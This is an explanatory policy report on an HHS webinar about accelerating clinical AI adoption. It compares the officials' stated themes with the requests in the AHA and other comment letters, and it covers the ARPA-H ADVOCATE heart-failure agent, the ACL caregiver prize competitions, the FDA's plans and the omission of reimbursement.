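HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026) is the transcript of a webinar in which officials discussed the responses. Arman Sharma, the department's deputy chief AI officer, said HHS had heard that people wanted coordination among its agencies, help with implementing and governing AI, and better ways to tell which tools are good. Another official, Mark Atalla, promised more on all three "over the coming weeks and months."

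No official named the AHA or any other commenter, or said how many commenters had raised each need. *The June 25 HHS Update on AI in Clinical Care* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) pointed out that HHS presented no analysis of the comments. The three needs appear in many of the letters, so HHS was fair to list them, but it left out liability, one of the most common complaints.

| HHS theme | Similar AHA request | What officials did not say |
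|---|---|---|
| Coordination across agencies | Fit AI policy into existing frameworks | Which overlapping rules HHS might combine or remove |
| Help with implementation and governance | Training and technical help for hospitals short of staff | How much help hospitals would get |
| Evaluation and benchmarking | Standards for monitoring devices and for developer transparency | Who would run the tests, and whether developers would have to take part |

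The officials didn't discuss the AHA's requests about addiction records, the security proposal, clinician review of insurers' denials or preemption of state health privacy laws. Sharma praised President Trump's effort to end the "patchwork" of state AI laws, but the AHA's main preemption request concerned privacy law.

Most of the webinar was about projects. The most ambitious was ADVOCATE, a program at ARPA-H, the HHS agency that funds high-risk medical research. ARPA-H wants teams to build an AI agent for people with heart failure that can do everything a clinician could do over the phone, including diagnosing problems and prescribing or changing medication. The agent would use patients' health records and data from wearable devices. Other teams would build a system to help people supervise the agent, and health systems would test it in randomized trials.

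Haider Warraich, who manages the program, said that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, so the agent could reach patients who now get little specialist care. But the agent would act itself instead of sending the patient to a clinician, while the Federation of American Hospitals and others assumed that a clinician would always make the final decision. If the agent prescribed a dangerous dose, a court might have no individual doctor's judgment to examine. The developer and the health system would need to agree in advance on who was responsible.

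The Administration for Community Living, which serves older people and people with disabilities, described a prize competition for AI tools that help caregivers. One track is for tools that support care in the home, and the other is for tools that help care organizations extend their workforce. The judging criteria include privacy, human accountability and affordability. A second competition rewards AI that helps coordinate care for people with complex needs who have both Medicare and Medicaid, or who have Medicare and may soon qualify for Medicaid. These projects could help some of the providers LeadingAge represents, but they would do little to help a hospital monitor a sepsis alert.

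Rick Abramson of the FDA said the agency was working toward clearer rules, oversight proportionate to risk, and attention to products before and after sale. These goals closely match the AHA's request for risk-based monitoring of devices. He gave no details because the policy was still in development.

When HHS described what it had heard, it left out reimbursement, one of the three policy tools in its original request. AdvaMed (2026), the device makers' group, had written that adoption depends on stable and predictable Medicare payment for providers. Commenters disagreed about the form payment should take. AMIA wanted Medicare to reward proven value rather than adoption itself. The Office of Advocacy suggested paying lower rates for some AI interpretations but allowing more frequent use. The Federation of American Hospitals said that payment policy shouldn't penalize providers when AI identifies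 high-risk conditions earlier or more accurately. Insurers worried about AI-assisted coding would probably want to limit that protection.

Officials didn't explain the omission. CMS published its 2027 payment proposals the following month, so they may have wanted to avoid discussing unfinished rules. They talked at length about costs and predicted that AI would be "deflationary." As evidence of what AI can do, Atalla cited a study in which an AI coach for people with prediabetes did no worse than a human one. That is encouraging for patients who can't get a human coach, but Atalla gave no figures comparing their costs.

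### HHS policy after the comments

Abramson promised at the webinar that the FDA would soon release ideas for public comment, and the agency published its discussion paper on generative AI less than eight weeks later. He said the FDA's themes came from public workshops, listening sessions and comments on the agency's own documents. The paper may also reflect responses to the HHS request, but its timing and its overlap with the AHA's views don't show that the AHA's letter influenced it.

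The same caution applies to the Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative, which HHS's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality launched on October 7. The AHA reported the launch without linking it to the February comments.

ONC proposed repealing the model card requirement six days after HHS published its request for comments in the Federal Register, so it had drafted the proposal before it could read the replies. The AHA and the MGMA defended certification-based transparency in their February 23 letters, and ONC went ahead with the repeal in October.
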